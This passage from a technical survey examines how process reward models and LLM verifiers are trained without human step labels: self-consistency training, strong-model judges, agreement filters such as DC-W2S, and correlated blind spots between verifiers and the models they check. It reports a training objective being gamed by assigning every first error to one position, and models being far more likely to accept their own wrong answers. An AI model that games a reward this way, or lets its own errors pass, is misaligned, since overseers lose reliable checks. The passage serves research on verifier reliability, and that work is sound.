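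The training used no information about correctness, so the improvement must come from better use of what the model already knew. The result is also higher than the 40.2 that Jia and colleagues got with final-answer labels, but their model was smaller, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of the labels.

The training rewards agreement among the model's own judgments, even when those judgments are false. Gadetsky and colleagues found that the joint score could become very high when the first error in every chain was assigned to the same position, regardless of where the errors actually were. They added a correction for this pattern, but a mistaken belief about mathematics could be just as consistent and much harder to notice.

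### Judges and agreement filters

A more common way to use prior knowledge is to have a strong model label the steps. How well this works depends heavily on the model. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, started with logical deductions that a symbolic prover had verified. They changed one step so that it no longer followed, then had the prover recompute the later steps from the false conclusion, so the position of the first error is known without human annotation. On 100 chains, Gemini 3.1 found the first error 82.5% of the time, GPT-5 57.5%, DeepSeek-V3.2 33.3% and GPT-4o 16.0%.

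Another approach is to compare several sources of labels and trust them more where they agree. Zhang and colleagues' filter, which kept chains only if a judge and rollouts placed the first error at the same step, worked well on ProcessBench. Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026), in *DC-W2S*, extend the idea to biology, where the questions concern how switching off one gene affects another. They collected labels from a judge with three different prompts and from rollouts by several models, and took a majority vote for each step. They then measured two kinds of agreement:

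- *Self-consensus*: how much the sources agree about the step.
- *Neighborhood consensus*: how much the sources agree, on average, about the 20 most similar steps in other chains.

Training only on steps with high agreement of both kinds used about 62% of the labels and worked nearly as well as training on all of them. Adding steps on which the sources disagreed but whose neighbors had high agreement helped further on a type of cell absent from the training data. These results measure how often the reward model picked a solution with the right final answer, so they don't show whether it found faulty steps.

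Chan and colleagues also prove a bound on the trained model's step errors, assuming that their reliability score for a step equals the probability that the majority label is correct. Checking this would require true step labels, and the assumption fails if the sources make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes are a real possibility here because the judge, the rollout models, the model that wrote the chains and the model being trained all belong to the Qwen3 family.

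### Shared blind spots

Suppose a verifier makes the same mistake as the model that wrote the cookie chain and computes 8 × 12 as 80. A judge with this error labels line 2 correct, and so does uPRM. Rollouts can expose the mistake because continuations from line 2 usually end in wrong answers. But if a second error cancels the first, the rollouts also reach the right answer, and an agreement filter keeps the false label with high confidence.

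Under TIPS, the result depends on what the verifier writes in its attempts. If every attempt approves the chain that ends in 5, they all get a reward of 0 and the verifier learns nothing. If one attempt marks the correct division in line 3 as wrong, it gets a reward for predicting that the final answer is wrong, and training reinforces the mistaken objection. For the chain that ends in 6, the attempts that approve every line get the reward. Final answers can therefore correct a blind spot only if the mistake affects the answer and the verifier sometimes flags it.

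Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two judges accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two judges each miss 20% of faulty steps, both miss 4% of them when their errors are independent and 12% when the correlation between their errors is 0.5. Assuming independence when errors are correlated in this way makes the judges' agreement look much more reliable than it is.

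To measure such errors, Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false statements. In one set of experiments, simple classifiers judged each statement from the models' internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the rate rose slightly. The judges' individual accuracy mattered more than whether they came from different families.

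Family seems to matter more when models judge solutions that other models wrote. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on nine benchmarks, including GSM8K and AIME. The more similar a verifier was to the model that wrote the solutions, the less it helped to select correct ones, and models gained least from checking their own work. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family. Using a verifier from a different family only partly solves this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that accurate models tend to make the same errors even when they come from different developers.

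Some mistakes are hard to detect for reasons other than shared beliefs. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that verifiers catch fewer of the errors that stronger models make, partly because those models rarely contradict themselves in obvious ways. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) finds the same pattern on GSM8K and MATH when a fixed verifier checks solutions from increasingly strong models. A verifier trained on today's chains may therefore miss more errors in a later model's chains, even if that model is from another family.

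The most direct evidence that models overlook their own mistakes comes from outside mathematics. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models answer questions about medical images and then judge wrong answers without knowing which model had given them. After adjustment for how lenient each model was and how convincing its errors were, a model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. Hiding the original answer and asking the model to solve the problem again didn't help much, because 79% of the new answers repeated the error or were compatible with it. An answer key would catch these wrong answers, but not a shared mistake in the reasoning behind a right answer.
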